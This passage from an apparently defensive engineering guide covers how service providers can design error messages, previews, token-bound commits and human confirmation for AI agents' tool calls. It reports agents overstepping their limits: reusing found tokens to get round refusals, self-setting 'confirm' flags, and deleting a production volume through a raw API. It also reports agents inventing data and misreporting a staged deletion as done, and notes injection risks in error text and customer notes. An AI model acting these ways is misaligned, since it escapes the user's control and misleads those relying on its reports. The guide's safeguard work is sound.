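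Warnings that named the wrong type of attack still reduced the rate to 9.9%, so much of the benefit may come from any specific warning making the model more cautious. The test used only attack prompts, so it didn't measure how often a cautious model would refuse legitimate requests, or whether such warnings prevent honest mistakes. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions the researchers collected contained any security guidance, so most providers could at least try adding some.

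### Error messages

After a failed call, an agent can retry, change the call, try another route or stop. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reports that agents often apologize when they get a bare error message because it doesn't explain how to recover. An apology is harmless, but repeating a payment or finding another way to carry out a deletion that was refused could cause harm.

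A useful error message answers four questions:

- Did anything change? The answer might be "nothing", "18 of 25 invoices were sent" or, after some timeouts, "unknown".
- Is it safe to send the same call again, and how long should the agent wait?
- What should the agent do next, such as correct a particular argument or call another tool?
- When should it stop and ask the user?

The July 2026 version of MCP marks a failed call with `isError` and leaves the details to the provider's text. Ordinary failed results have no standard fields for the cause, the argument to fix, the delay before a retry or whether a retry is safe, according to Mehan (2026) in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*. Mehan examined 21 failures from ten servers. The text identified the cause in 19 cases and what needed fixing in 18, but it never stated whether a retry was safe or whether anything had changed.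 Three failures weren't marked as errors. Mehan caused only harmless failures, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending the wrong type of argument, so the sample includes no timeouts or half-finished writes, where it matters most to know whether a retry is safe and whether anything has changed.

#### What helps agents recover

Several experiments suggest that stating what to do next helps more than explaining what went wrong. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two small open models played 50 text-adventure games. In each game, a model wrote a short plan of commands and could revise it up to three times. When the game rejected invalid commands without explanation, the models won 14 and 8 games. Identifying the faulty command raised this only to 18 and 9. Also listing commands valid at that point raised it to 36 and 29. The same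 information in ordinary prose worked about as well, with 35 and 29 wins.

Mehan replayed the 21 failures to two small models, five times each. Adding a code for the cause didn't help either model choose the right response. Stating the right response in a sentence raised the better model's score from 42 to 105 out of 105. Mehan notes that this mostly shows the model following an instruction, but that is enough for a provider writing error messages.

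*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by how the agent should respond. The agent should repeat a call after a temporary failure, correct it if the error names a bad value, and stop and tell the user if neither would help. Given only the original error message, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Adding one sentence of guidance to the message improved the next action of five of the six models after temporary and correctable errors.

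The same study also tested software that classified errors by their wording and added guidance. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of visible errors. A version that was given the type of each error did better, by 16.8 points with small models and 18.5 with larger ones. The provider is well placed to supply the error type because its own service produced the error.

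Encouraging an agent to retry a call is safe only if repeating the call does no harm. Woo and colleagues tested read-only tools and warn that encouraging retries with other tools could duplicate a payment. The invoicing company should therefore suggest retrying `list_invoices` but not `send_invoices`, unless the service can recognise a repeated request.

Listing valid alternatives also carries a risk in tools that make changes. Suppose `delete_closed_customer` rejects a call with the message "Postcode doesn't match, expected EH6 7AB". The agent can then copy the expected postcode into a second call and delete the wrong customer, much as the models in Yao and colleagues' experiment supplied the missing `confirm` flag. A provider can safely list the allowed values of a status field, but it shouldn't reveal the answer to a safety check.

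#### Rewriting "permission denied"

Suppose the owner of the invoicing account withdraws the agent's permission to send invoices, but the host still has an old list of tools. The agent calls `send_invoices` and receives this:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "403: permission denied"}]
}
```

If an error message doesn't explain why an agent can't send invoices, the token may have expired or been set up wrongly, or the owner may not want the agent to send them. In the first two cases, looking for a working token is a sensible way to finish the task. A coding agent with a shell may then find and use an administrator's token.

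Woo and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem. They gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access, and ran it with two models. Without guidance, the agent made several requests per run. It reported the problem in 67% of runs with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one, and in the remaining runs it wrote a results file with invented data. With guidance to stop and tell the user, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample is small, and the guidance came in a separate message in the user's turn, where a provider can't normally put text. The experiment also didn't test whether agents look for another credential.

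The company rewrites the error like this:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No invoices were sent. The account owner has turned off sending for this connection. Repeating the call will not help. Do not try another token or tool. Tell the user that the owner can change this under Settings, Connections."
  }],
  "structuredContent": {
    "code": "sending_turned_off",
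    "changed": false,
    "retry_same_call": false,
    "next_step": "tell_user"
  }
}
```

The text explains why the request was refused and how the model can legitimately proceed. Below it, the company has added its own fields for hosts that choose to read them. HTTP has a similar standard, Problem Details, which provides a fixed code for software and an explanation for people.

An agent also needs a way to stop and ask. Anthropic added a question tool to Claude Code that pauses the agent until the user answers.

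### Responses to successful calls

The invoicing company could replace "Customer deleted" with a response that identifies the customer and the effects:

```json
{
  "environment": "live",
  "deleted_customer": "Harbour Bakery, 12 Shore Street, Leith",
  "records_affected": {"customers": 1, "invoices": 46},
  "undo": {
    "tool": "restore_customer",
    "undo_id": "undo_7fk2m9xq",
    "expires": "2026-12-20"
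  }
}
```

Each field can expose a different mistake:

- The environment shows whether the call reached live data or a test copy. Read tools should return it as well, so that the model has this information before it changes anything.
- The name and address let the model compare the result with the request, and let the bookkeeper spot the wrong bakery in the agent's summary.
- The counts expose a call that did too much. An agent that meant to mark one invoice as paid has a clear reason to stop if the response shows 37.
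- The undo identifier lets the agent or a person reverse this particular deletion without searching for it. It works only if the service can restore the data, which a later section discusses.

The case for returning the target and the counts after every change rests on reasoning about how mistakes are discovered, because the published experiments mostly measure whether agents finish tasks. Anthropic's advice on responses is mainly about saving context. Anthropic recommends returning readable fields, leaving out technical ones, and letting the agent choose between concise and detailed formats. In its Slack example, the concise response takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206, but the concise one omits the identifiers needed for later calls. A provider can shorten search results this way and still return the target and the counts after every change.

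Shortened results can also mislead agents. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default, and Anthropic advises providers who cut a response short to include instructions for getting the rest. If `list_invoices` returns the first 50 of 412 unpaid invoices without a note such as "Showing 50 of 412", the agent may tell the bookkeeper that only 50 are unpaid.

Anthropic also advises testing such choices on realistic tasks, with some held back for the final comparison. In its own tests on held-back tasks, further rewriting improved even the tools its researchers had written by hand. The provider should read the transcripts as well as the scores. For instance, Anthropic noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, and fixed this by improving the search tool's description.

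#### Results that look normal but are wrong

Some failures look like successes, such as a cached error page returned in place of an article or a negative price. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents software that checks each result against rules learned from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves it in place and adds a note naming the problem and listing tools that could help.

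On difficult ToolMaze tasks with hidden faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while adding more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. Agents could still ignore the notes, and in runs without faults the notes hurt performance on some tasks and improved it on others.

The provider can catch many of these cases more easily. If the customer database is unavailable, `find_customers` should return an error instead of an empty list, because an agent may take the empty list to mean that the customer doesn't exist and create a duplicate.

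### Where text stops working

Models don't always follow the instructions they're given. In one of Woo and colleagues' test setups, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. When the researchers added "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When they put the guidance in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59. The position of the text mattered more than how firmly they worded it, and the provider doesn't control that position. Larger models have also broken explicit written rules, in incidents described in a later section.

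Even with the tailored warnings that Shi and colleagues tested, about one attack in fifteen succeeded. A warning is a poor substitute for fixing the flawed code when the provider can do so. It makes more sense as an interim measure, or when someone connects a server whose code they can't change.

A dishonest provider can use the same methods. Wang and colleagues improved the description of one server in each group of five similar ones, and GPT-4o mini then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A server could attract calls just as well by exaggerating what it does. Error messages carry a similar risk, because a model that reliably follows good recovery advice may also follow an error message that tells it to send a file to a stranger. Woo and colleagues warn that moving error text into the user's turn, which often improved recovery, could give such instructions more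 authority.

An honest provider can also pass on hostile text by accident. If a customer writes "mark all my invoices as paid" in the notes on an invoice, `list_invoices` will return it along with the amounts. The provider should keep text written by customers in its own labelled field and never copy it into the part of an error message that tells the agent what to do. The label may help the model treat the note as data, but write tools still need their own checks in case the model follows it.

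## Endpoints that preview or validate an action before it runs

A good response to a successful call can show the agent that it changed 37 invoices instead of one. That may be soon enough to correct a database update, but by then `send_invoices` has already emailed customers. A provider can give the agent this information earlier, with calls that check or describe an action without carrying it out.

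"Dry run" can mean validation, a preview, or a staged change. Validation checks whether the service would accept a request. A preview also describes what the request would change. With a staged change, the service records the request but doesn't carry it out until somebody commits it in a separate step.

### What existing services offer

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a `DryRun` flag on EC2, its service for renting virtual servers. According to AWS's *dryRun*, the flag checks only permissions, and the service returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An agent that has to stop, resize and restart a server can therefore check beforehand whether it has permission for all three steps. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says `DryRunOperation` means that the request "would have succeeded", but an agent about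 to stop the wrong server would get the same response. A model may also mistake the error for a failure, so a provider that wraps such a flag in a tool should translate the error into a plain sentence.

Google's API design rule *Change validation* (AIP-163) describes a request field called `validate_only`. When a request sets this field, the service should return the same response as it would for the real request, without performing the action. It must run every check and fail if the real request would fail, but it can omit values that don't exist yet, such as a generated identifier. The field is optional for most APIs but required for changes to resources that other software manages from a written description of the desired state. Google's *Required change validation* describes an automatic check for the field.

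The Google Ads API returns only errors for a `validate_only` request, less than some other APIs return for a field of the same name, so an agent learns whether its request is valid but not what it would do. It is also easy to set such a flag where it has no effect. Maia (2021), in *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service*, set `validate_only` on the program's client object, and the calls still changed live data.

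With a separate preview tool, an agent can't run the real action by forgetting a flag. Hosts can also run previews unattended, as they can with read-only tools.

Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, has one of the most thorough previews. *KEP-576* (2018) describes how the server processes a dry run like any other request, filling in defaults, merging edits and running its checks, but returns the resulting object without saving it. Organisations can also connect outside programs, called admission webhooks, that check or alter each change. Because a webhook might send a message or update another system, Kubernetes rejects the dry run unless every webhook involved has declared that it supports dry runs. The command-line program also has a weaker client mode, which prints the object it would send without sending it.

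Railway, a company that hosts applications, stages the edits a user makes in its dashboard. *Staged Changes* explains that the dashboard collects these edits and shows the old and new values side by side. The user can discard individual edits and apply the rest together with one click on "Deploy". Networking changes apply immediately, which could surprise a user who is used to edits waiting.

Railway's own agent also stages destructive operations for review, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In May 2026, a user reported that this agent had erased the storage of a crashed database and suggested looking for a backup (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated reply pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so the data should still be there. The thread closed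 without the user confirming this. If the reply was right, staging protected the data, but the agent described a proposed deletion as a finished one. A staging tool's response should therefore begin with something like "Staged, not applied".

### Tying the commit to the preview

Most of these interfaces don't tie a preview to the request that follows it, so an agent can validate one request and then send another. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, explicitly allows this. Its `intent.resolve` method turns a written goal into a proposed job with the parameters filled in, and the agent can change the proposal or skip the method. The instrument checks every job it receives, so *LAP* calls the method "a convenience, not a safety mechanism".

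That works when the service can recognise a dangerous request from its parameters. The invoicing company can't do this for `send_invoices`, because a customer might legitimately send 12 invoices or 412. The limit of 25 invoices per call also makes a month-end run tedious. The company therefore splits the action into two tools:

- `preview_send_invoices(filter)` finds the matching invoices, stores the list, and returns a summary and a token. The token is a random string that identifies the stored list for ten minutes.
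- `send_invoices(preview_token, expected_count)` emails the invoices on the stored list. It doesn't accept a filter, and the service offers agents no other way to send.

The company keeps the list in its database, so any copy of the server can handle the second call. It stores several other things with the list, and each prevents a different error:

| Stored with the token | What could happen without it |
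|---|---|
| The exact invoices | The agent previews 12 invoices and sends a different set |
| The version of each invoice and the recipient's address | A customer pays after the preview and still gets a demand |
| The account and connection | Another session uses a token that leaked into a message |
| The expiry time | The agent finds an old token in its context and sends last week's batch |
| Whether the token has been used | A retry after a timeout emails everybody again |

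Binding the arguments also protects against changes that the model didn't make. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested ten harnesses, the programs that run agents and pass on their calls, and found that all ten altered some calls. Since `send_invoices` takes only a token and a count, an altered call will almost certainly fail instead of invoicing different customers.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), which tested 640 code edits to 224 files, shows why the state of the records matters. When a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed without corrupting the file. A list of invoice versions likewise lets the system detect that the records have changed since the agent read them. A later section covers version checks on ordinary writes.

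The company must choose which changes make a preview out of date. If every edit to a customer's notes counts, large batches will rarely go through. If only payments and address changes count, and each invoice has a one in a thousand chance of either within ten minutes, a batch of 12 would still be affected about 1% of the time and a batch of 412 about a third of the time. Refusing the whole batch would be irritating at month-end. The company could instead drop the changed invoices and list them in the response, since this can only reduce the number of invoices the agent sends.

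If the server crashes after marking a token as used but before sending the emails, the emails aren't sent and the token can't be used again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes permits that move from issued to prepared to committed. The software records "prepared" before it contacts the outside service and includes a key with the request. After a crash, it can resend the request with the same key, and a service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

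### Twelve overdue customers, 412 recipients

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to resend the invoices of the 12 customers who are overdue. The agent previews the filter `{"status": "unpaid"}` and forgets to add `"overdue": true`. It receives this:

```json
{
  "status": "preview only, nothing sent",
  "recipients": 412,
  "overdue": 12,
  "not_yet_due": 400,
  "preview_token": "pv_9k3mx7qd",
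  "expires_in_seconds": 600
}
```

An agent that reads the response carefully will correct the filter, see 12 recipients in the new preview and commit that preview. If it misses the discrepancy and calls `send_invoices` with this token and an expected count of 12, the service refuses because the stored list has 412 invoices.

The agent could also copy 412 from the preview into the commit, so the numbers would match and 412 emails would go out. The preview has to show the number because that is its purpose.

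The company therefore asks for `expected_count` in the preview call too, before the model has seen the result. If it doesn't match the actual count, the service returns the summary without a token. The count in the `send_invoices` call is still useful because a host that asks the bookkeeper to approve the call can show her "12" beside the token, which means nothing to her.

An agent can still preview again with an expected count of 412. The service records both attempts, so it can involve a person when the number changes. The counts don't help if the agent misread the bookkeeper's request.

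### What a preview leaves out

A preview can be wrong if it uses different code from the real action. If one programmer writes the query for the preview and another writes the query for sending, the two can gradually diverge until the preview shows 12 recipients and the real action reaches 15. Kubernetes reduces this risk by running the normal code for the preview and stopping before it saves. The invoicing company's stored list avoids the risk because `send_invoices` doesn't search again.

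Neither method covers what happens after the action. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes, a server-side dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. A configuration can therefore pass the dry run and still fail when Kubernetes tries to fetch the program it names. Emailing an invoice can also trigger events outside the service, such as an automatic payment by a customer's accounting software. The company can't predict these events, but it can list the connected systems it will notify and state that the preview doesn't include their reactions.

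Agents can also skip a preview if another route to the action exists. Abdelwahab describes a customer's agent that found a token on the user's machine and called Railway's raw API to delete a production volume. The dashboard staged changes and let users undo deletions for 48 hours, but the API deleted the volume at once. Railway responded by applying the 48-hour period to API deletions too.

A preview covers one action at a time, so an agent can approve a series of steps that each look reasonable but don't make sense together. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back emails and other external effects until the whole task has passed its checks. The agent builder is usually better placed to do this than any single API provider, because a task often involves several providers.

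### Experiments with agents

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes the most complete interface of this kind, for a system that manages work orders for businesses with many branches. Its tools can support six steps: search, resolve, preview, execute, verify and recover. When an agent asks for a repair ticket at the "downtown branch", the preview shows which branch the service found and which employee it assigned. The preview is useful here because the model couldn't have supplied either detail itself.

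They compared the interface with a conventional API on 50 tasks, using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Two people judged the results:

| | Conventional API | Six-step interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 | 44 |
| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Tasks needing human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average delay | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average tokens | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The improvement is large, but the experiment made all its changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the preview contributed. Pan and Hou credit the drop in invented identifiers to having the service accept descriptions and resolve them itself. They didn't count harmful actions. The costs are also unclear, because the measured averages rose but a separate calculation in the paper estimates a net saving per task.

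Their protocol also lets an agent go straight from choosing a record to executing the action. Only 25 of the 85 tools offer a preview, and another 22 make changes without one. When an action needs a person's approval, the system saves the parameters and later runs the action with exactly those parameters, which gives the same protection as binding a token to the arguments.

The evidence for simple validation is clearer. *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's actions before they run, for example whether a file or package exists. On 2,508 actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught roughly 72% of the invalid actions, judging by its published scores. Agents corrected more than 95% of these calls after the feedback. Althoubi's checker for shell commands caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10% of valid ones. Every false alarm came from checking command options against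 incomplete help text, which a provider can avoid because it has the actual definition of its tool.

Whether a model can catch its own error by reviewing a plan is a separate matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents on office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and counted changes that the user hadn't authorized. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the researchers told three models to list their intended changes before making any:

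| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes | After listing changes first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% |

Only the improvement for Qwen was statistically significant. Task completion fell by 2 to 7 points. The instruction was in the prompt, and no service enforced it. Because the model wrote the list itself, the list could reflect only the model's existing assumptions. A provider's preview would have done better on an error like the missing overdue filter, because the 412 comes from the database.

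Many of the benchmark's failures were of a different kind. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. Models often forwarded one without asking which the user meant. A preview would show the email the model had picked and could include the other, but the model would still have to decide to ask the user.

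## Confirmation that the service obtains from a person

A service can refuse to act until a person has approved, rather than rely on the model to ask the user. This works only if the model cannot supply the approval itself.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | Can the model supply the approval? | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| `confirm=true` argument | Yes | That the call contained the argument |
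| Prompt shown by the host | Not normally | Nothing |
| MCP elicitation | Not if the host follows the specification | That the host returned an answer |
| Page or device the agent can't operate | No | Who approved, and what they approved |

The `confirm` flag fails the test because models can set it without asking the user. In the experiment described in the first section, models set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts at a deletion that the user hadn't requested. Yao and colleagues also looked at the deletion that the user had requested. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the one model that never attempted the unrequested deletion, set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server required it and without asking the user. This did no harm there, but the server couldn't use the flag to determine whether anyone had agreed.

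The invoicing company's `preview_token` has the same weakness, because the model can copy it into the second call without the bookkeeper seeing the list.

A host prompt holds back the call until the user responds, but the service can't rely on it. The service can't choose the host or see whether a prompt appeared, and the user may have clicked "always allow" earlier.

Elicitation lets the server ask the question. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), it works like this:

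1. The host forwards a tool call.
2. Instead of a result, the server returns a message and a short form, which can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and lists of choices.
3. The host shows the form, makes clear which server is asking, and lets the user accept, decline or dismiss it.
4. The host sends the original call again with the answer attached, and the server acts or refuses.

The host's software writes the message that contains the answer "accept", so the server depends on the host having actually shown the form to a person. Elicitation also works only on hosts that support it, and the server has to decide what to do when a host doesn't.

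In the strongest designs, the user gives approval directly to the service rather than through the host. MCP added a URL mode to elicitation in November 2025, in which the server returns a web address instead of a form. The host must show the user the full address, get her consent to open it, and open it in a way that prevents the host and the model from reading the page. She then deals directly with the provider's website. MCP requires this mode for passwords and payment credentials.

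In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check its own records for whether she approved anything there. It also has to check that the person who opened the page is the one whose agent made the request, for example by comparing her login on the website with the account behind the tool call. Otherwise somebody could send the link to a colleague, who might approve the request thinking it was their own.

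Even this fails if the agent operates the browser where the bookkeeper is logged in, because the agent can press "Approve" too. The page needs to require something the agent can't access, such as a fingerprint on her phone.

### How often anyone asks

Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out how often a person gets to decide. They sampled 1,000 repositories from MCP's official registry and counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different companies labelled each sampled tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

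An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation nor an annotation, and 20% have only an annotation. Another 8.9% have a check that the model can satisfy on its own, such as a `confirm` flag. Only 0.5% require an answer from a person before they run.

Servers that use elicitation often stop requiring the user's confirmation when they can't ask for it. In the sample, 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 30 go ahead anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

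A service can't rely on the host to ask a person for approval. Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 have no approval step in a default setup, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 software kits for building agents. Seven others ask for approval before ordinary MCP calls. Codex CLI decides whether to ask from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. In all the hosts except these two, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the host asked.

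To see how the two sides combine, the researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the call would run without anyone's approval. They then calculated what several changes would do:

| Change | Runs unapproved | Server refuses | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
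| Every host asks unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers a separate group of tools that an automatic search flagged as possibly destructive but the labellers judged non-destructive.

Having every host relay elicitation requests would barely help, because so few tools send them. Changing the hosts' default would help most, but it would also cause many more needless prompts. If only the servers became strict about confirmation, most calls would fail, because most hosts can't relay the request.

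These percentages count pairs of tools and hosts, so a tool that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one. They also depend on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the 60.7% fell to 47.5%. The automatic search missed most of the destructive tools, and including them would raise the 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

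The labels also have some errors. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58, but found that the models had labeled some reversible actions destructive. Correcting this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. The study describes default settings, which users can change, and didn't measure whether people read the prompts they get. None of this undermines the main finding about servers, because a result near 90% would still be high after correcting quite large mistakes in the labels. The result stayed between 87% and 91% when the researchers left out any one of the repositories with missed tools.

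Majeed and colleagues' 37.2%, given in the first section, is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) in Yao and colleagues' sample that ask under a fixed rule, but the two studies measure different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues looked at what happens in a fresh installation. Majeed and colleagues list the chat application 5ire as asking before each call, for example, but Yao and colleagues recorded no approval step by default. The two teams may also have read different versions.

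Many developers seem to prefer to set limits in advance. In 77.2% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, the user can switch tools or servers on and off. The most common combination, at 40.0%, was such a list plus logging, with no approval step. A list of allowed tools limits what the agent can do, but once `delete_closed_customer` is on the list, nothing in the list stops the agent from using it on the wrong bakery. A fifth of the applications had neither a list nor an approval step. A language model did most of the labelling here too, and it was right in 96.5% of cases in a check of 30 applications.

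### Standards a service can use

Web services have standard ways to ask a user for more than an ordinary login. Most build on OAuth, a standard for letting an application act on a user's account. An authorization server logs the user in, asks for consent and gives the application a token, which the application sends with every request.

#### Fresh proof of who is there

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, describe how a service can demand a stronger or more recent login for a particular request. Suppose the invoicing company requires a login within the past five minutes before anyone changes its bank details:

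1. The agent's software sends the change with its usual token.
2. The service refuses with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and states its requirement, here a `max_age` of 300 seconds. It can also list acceptable kinds of login in a field called `acr_values`.
3. The software sends the user's browser to the authorization server with the same requirement.
4. She logs in again, and the authorization server issues a new token that records when and how she did so. Renewing the token later doesn't change the recorded time.
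5. The software repeats the request with the new token, and the service checks the record and accepts it.

This proves that a person was present recently, but not that she wanted this particular change. For the rest of the five minutes, the agent can use the same token to change the bank details to something else.

MCP's scope step-up has a similar name to step-up authentication but does less. When a server receives a token without the necessary permission, it returns the error `insufficient_scope`, and the host requests a token with wider permission. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that this is unrelated to checking that a person is present, and that MCP's authorization rules leave out the step-up authentication standard.

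Scope step-up still supports least privilege, since an agent can start with read-only access and ask for more only when a task needs it. But Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that hosts include the permissions they already have in each new request, so a long session tends to end with a broad token. Support also lags behind the specification. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test in which the example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit didn't yet handle the flow as specified.

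#### Approval of one exact action

Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad, such as "may issue refunds". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extends OAuth so that an application can ask for permission for a specific action, such as transferring 123.50 euros to Merchant A. The application sends a structured description of the action, the authorization server shows it to the user, and the approved description accompanies the token. The service then compares each request with that description.

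The extension requires the authorization server to reject descriptions with unknown types or fields. The provider must work out how to decide whether a request falls within what the user approved, because that depends on the API and there is no standard rule for it. The extension also doesn't limit a token to a single use, so if a token lasts an hour, the service itself has to make sure that the agent doesn't pay Merchant A twice.

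Services also have no standard way yet to tell an application exactly which approval it's missing. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error message for this, but the proposal was still a draft in June.

European payment law has required something similar since September 2019. Under Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a customer who approves an online payment must see the amount and the payee. Her approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. When she approves a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees. The regulation allows exceptions, including for some small payments.

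#### Approval on another device

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually called CIBA, is a standard that lets a user log in and approve a request without being at the device where the application runs, as browser logins require. The application contacts the authorization server directly and identifies the user. The server immediately returns a request number and contacts her on a separate device, often her phone, where she logs in and approves. Meanwhile the application either checks at intervals for the answer or waits for the server to notify it.

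The application can set an expiry time for the request and attach a short `binding_message`, which both devices display so that the user can match the request on her phone to the task that caused it. The standard also allows for a secret code, known to the user, that the application must supply before the server will contact her phone, which reduces unwanted requests.

CIBA suits agents that run while nobody is watching. Its requests can include the structured descriptions that Lodderstedt and colleagues defined, so a phone can show the amount and the payee. A notification with fixed wording, such as "Approve sign-in?", would leave out these details.

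### Purchases by agents

An agent that shops for somebody raises the same problem, but also involves a merchant and a card company. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, has the user cryptographically sign statements called mandates. If she is present, she signs a cart mandate that fixes the goods and the price. Otherwise, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets limits such as a maximum price. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, uses a payment token restricted to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, from January 2026, covers the wider shopping process and can use AP2's mandates for payment.

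When the user signs a cart, its goods and price are fixed. An intent mandate for "running shoes under £120" caps the loss at £120, but the agent can still buy the wrong size. The user doesn't have to be present for the purchase, but she gives up checking the details, so the mandate has to limit her loss to an amount she can afford.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) turns these ideas into requirements for approving agent actions in general, and lists AP2 and CIBA as earlier designs of the same kind. The paper's open-source gateway calculates a digest of the proposed action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes, and the user's device signs the digest. The gateway builds the approval screen from typed data so that two different actions never produce the same screen. Each approval covers every argument of the call, and the gateway limits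 how many approval requests a person can receive. The paper also reports cases in which the design doesn't help.

### What asking costs

The most obvious drawback of confirmation is that prompts for harmless actions teach people to approve without reading. A service that can use its own data to decide when to prompt can do so less often than a host that has only a tool's name, arguments and annotations. For example, it can allow a £5 refund without confirmation but require it for a £500 refund, although both calls use the same tool.

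A model can also wear a person down by repeating a request, either because it keeps trying to complete its task or because it is following a planted instruction. The service should count approval requests, combine duplicates and block further requests for a while after a refusal.

Agents running unattended need a rule for when nobody can answer a confirmation request. The hosts that Yao and colleagues studied differ in how they handle this. Codex CLI, run without a user present, refused every deletion because no one could approve it, which may waste a night's work. Crush, another coding agent, approves calls automatically in that situation, which removes the check when nobody is watching. A provider can instead store the request until morning and let the agent carry on with other tasks.

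A server can't see what the host did, so it may run a call that no one confirmed or refuse one that the user already approved. The developers of one MCP server, for the mapping program QGIS, skip their own confirmation by default because they expect hosts to ask. A server for Kubernetes goes ahead by default if elicitation isn't available. Neither server protects the user on a host that doesn't prompt. If every destructive tool required its own answer from the user, then in 14.4% of all pairs across the 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host.

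Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server would refuse an action only when nobody had asked the user. This would remove many double prompts. But the server would have to rely on the host's declaration, which wouldn't show what the user saw, so this approach suits deleting a draft better than making a large payment.

### Refunding £48

Suppose the invoicing company adds refunds. The bookkeeper types, "Refund Harbour Bakery the £48 they overpaid on invoice 2093." The bakery had paid £528 for a £480 invoice. The agent finds the payment but confuses the overpayment with the invoice total, and calls `request_refund(payment_ref, amount)` with an amount of 480.

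The service checks that the payment belongs to this account and that £480 is no more than what remains of it after earlier refunds. Both checks pass. The service doesn't move any money, and instead stores a record:

```json
{
  "refund_id": "rf_6tq2mw8x",
  "status": "waiting_for_approval",
  "invoice": "2093",
  "payee": "Harbour Bakery, 3 Mill Lane, card ending 4471",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
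  "expires_in_seconds": 900
}
```

The service returns "No refund made. Waiting for the account owner's approval on her phone" to the agent and sends the owner a notification through the company's own app, which works with any host. The screen shows the amount, the payee and the invoice, all taken from the service's records. Any reason the agent gave for the refund appears below under the label "Written by the agent", because a planted instruction could have influenced it.

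The bookkeeper would approve by using her fingerprint to unlock a key stored on the phone. The key would sign a digest of the record, so her approval would cover only £480 to this card. But she notices that the amount should be £48 and declines. The service closes the request and tells the agent that the owner declined and that a different amount needs a new request. The agent asks her what went wrong, then requests £48, and she approves.

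The service now refunds the amount in the stored record. The agent has no tool that carries out a refund, so it can't alter the amount after the approval. The service marks the record as used before it contacts the payment company, which prevents a second refund under the same approval. The next section covers what happens if the connection then fails.

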